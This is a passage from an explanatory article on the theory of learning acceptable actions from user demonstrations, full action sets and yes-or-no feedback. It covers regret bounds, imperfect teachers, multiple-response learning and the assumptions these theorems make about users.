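of the rounds. With action 1 as the odd one out, the rule {2, 3} is wrong only when the user shows action 1, which is a third of the time. The regret is therefore at least a ninth of all rounds, or 100 extra mistakes in 900 rounds and 1,000 in 9,000. Further demonstrations never help. Hanneke and colleagues use the same three rules to show that this isn't peculiar to learning round by round. Even with a training set of any size drawn at random, a learner's expected error rate can be a ninth higher than that of the best rule.

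If the learner also hears whether its own action was right, this example becomes easy. It can try each action 50 times and see that one of them succeeds much less often than the others. For any list of rules, Pour and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds need only grow in proportion to

√(d × k × T log T)

where k is the number of actions and d is the number of mistakes that even the best learner might make if some rule were always right. Their method simulates a large panel of advisers, each of which learns from a different small selection of past rounds. It then uses the yes-or-no answers to work out which adviser to follow.

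Since √(T log T) grows more slowly than T, the number of extra mistakes per round shrinks towards zero. But in the three-action example, the general bound drops below T/9 only after more than ten thousand rounds, so it offers no useful guarantee to a user who leaves a few dozen marks. The simple method of trying each action would do far better in that example.

When the learner sees the full sets, regret in the example is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 mistakes, however many rounds there are. The limit can be constant partly because the test for rules is strict. When only action 1 is acceptable, all three rules count as mistaken, but the learner may still be right.

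Joshi and colleagues also allow imperfect teachers. Their guarantee still holds because they judge the learner and the teacher by the same fixed rule, and that rule is on the list. The sets in the three-action example are neither fixed nor on the list.

### A teacher who leaves out the useful answer

Demonstrations can also fail when one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with three labels, which in a battle could stand for holding position, attacking on the left and attacking on the right. Under most of the candidate rules, holding is acceptable in every state, and so is one of the two attacks, which may differ from state to state. Under one other rule, both attacks are acceptable in every state and holding never is.

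The agent can learn whether holding position is acceptable from a single full set of acceptable actions. It can also learn this from a single yes-or-no answer, if it holds position and the user marks it. After that, the agent can always be right by holding every time if holding is acceptable, or by attacking on the left every time if it isn't.

But suppose the teacher only ever demonstrates attacks. The learner sees some attacks on the left and some on the right, which fits both kinds of rule. If there are so many states that the next one is almost always unfamiliar, and the rules cover every way of assigning attacks to states, the old demonstrations don't help the learner choose an attack either. Say the learner holds position with probability h in an unfamiliar state. Under the special rule, it is wrong with probability h. Under a rule that allows holding, and whose acceptable attack is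 equally likely to be on either side, it is wrong with probability (1 − h)/2. The worst-case error is smallest at h = 1/3, where the learner is wrong a third of the time under either rule.

This is consistent with the logarithmic bound. With n states there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the attacks, so log₂|R| is about n. The bound is therefore useful only when the demonstrations far outnumber the states, whereas one yes-or-no answer is enough for any n.

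The example also suggests which lists of rules an agent can learn from demonstrations. A teacher may show only actions that several rules accept, so the learner has to find actions that satisfy all of those rules at once. Hanneke and colleagues combine each group of up to ℓ + 1 rules into a new rule that accepts only the actions every rule in the group accepts. They prove that if the total number of actions is finite and no state has more than ℓ acceptable actions, the original list is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the list of combined rules is learnable from full sets.

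Lists that pass this test can still require far more demonstrations than full sets. For a target error rate ε (unrelated to ε+ and ε−), the number of full sets needed grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of demonstrations can grow as 1/ε^ℓ. Reducing the target from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many full sets. With up to three acceptable actions per state, it can take about a thousand times as many demonstrations.

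That is the worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues note that some lists of equal complexity need only about 1/ε demonstrations. The constants are also small, so for the simplest list with ℓ = 2 and a target of 0.1%, the proven minimum is 28 demonstrations. The theorem therefore describes how quickly the requirement can grow as the target falls, but a designer can't use it to calculate how many demonstrations to collect.

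Learning from yes-or-no answers isn't always as efficient as in the example. The general bound grows with the number of possible actions, k, because random tries test any particular action only once in k attempts on average. For whole chatbot responses, k is extremely large and no limit ℓ is realistic.

### Returning more than one answer

A chatbot can show the user two responses instead of one. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies how returning several responses changes the number of demonstrations an agent needs when the teacher is imperfect. The agent returns k responses and is scored on the best one, and its goal is to do nearly as well as the teacher does with a single response.

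Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of which is correct, and the teacher gives the correct one 52% of the time. An agent that guesses is right 50% of the time, two percentage points below the teacher. To get within one point of the teacher, it has to work out which answer the teacher gives more often. Telling 52% from 48% with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations. If the teacher were right only 50.2% of the time, it would take about 170,000. An agent that returns both answers always includes the correct one and needs no demonstrations.

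Chakraborty and Ma prove that using two answers instead of one reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, however bad the teacher is. Here ε is how far the agent may fall short of the teacher. If the teacher is perfect, order 1/ε demonstrations are enough even with one answer.

Allowing more than two answers also reduces the part of the requirement that depends on the number of rules, from log|R| to log|R|/log k, where k is the number of answers. For a million rules, this ratio is about 20 with two answers and 6 with ten. Joshi and colleagues had found the same saving for perfect teachers. This saving can disappear if one agent has to match the teacher under every candidate rule at once, as a designer might want when users have different standards, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

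These results assume that someone can recognise the best answer. That is reasonable when a program can be tested or a user is choosing between two drafts, but less so when the user can't tell which of two medical explanations is right. The method doesn't work for a soldier in Wargus, because the soldier has to commit to one attack.

### What the theorems assume about the user

The guarantees for perfect teachers can fail after a single wrong mark. If the user in the four-rule example shows target 1 by mistake, the learner sets the weight of rule D to zero, and no later mark can restore it. Joshi and colleagues also have a softer version that reduces a rule's weight without deleting it, so the correct rule can recover. But that version is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the teacher. If a fifth of the teacher's demonstrations are wrong, the agent may be wrong about a fifth of the time.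 The error rates ε+ and ε− are meant for a more ambitious goal, learning what the user really wants despite the mistakes.

The regret bounds of Pour and colleagues don't cover such slips either, even though they allow every rule to be wrong. They assume that in every round, the answer the user shows belongs to the true acceptable set and the yes or no is accurate. A user who accidentally marks a bad attack good breaks the first assumption.

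The designer also needs a list of candidate rules that contains the user's rule, or one close to it. This list plays the same role as δ in the expected any-label loss. In the four-rule example, a good mark on target 2 leaves only C and D as possible rules, and whether target 3 is acceptable depends on which of them is right. A designer might be able to write a sensible list for a game with a few features, but nobody has one for a person's taste in chatbot responses, and a list broad enough to be safe raises the number of demonstrations needed.

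Finally, the theorems don't account for how users choose what to mark. The bounds on error rates apply when the training states are a random sample of the states the agent will face later, and the regret bounds require feedback in every round. If Wargus users mostly marked critical moments, the theorems guarantee nothing about the agent's routine decisions. A theorem about ordinary marks would need error rates for good and bad marks and a model of which states and actions users mark.
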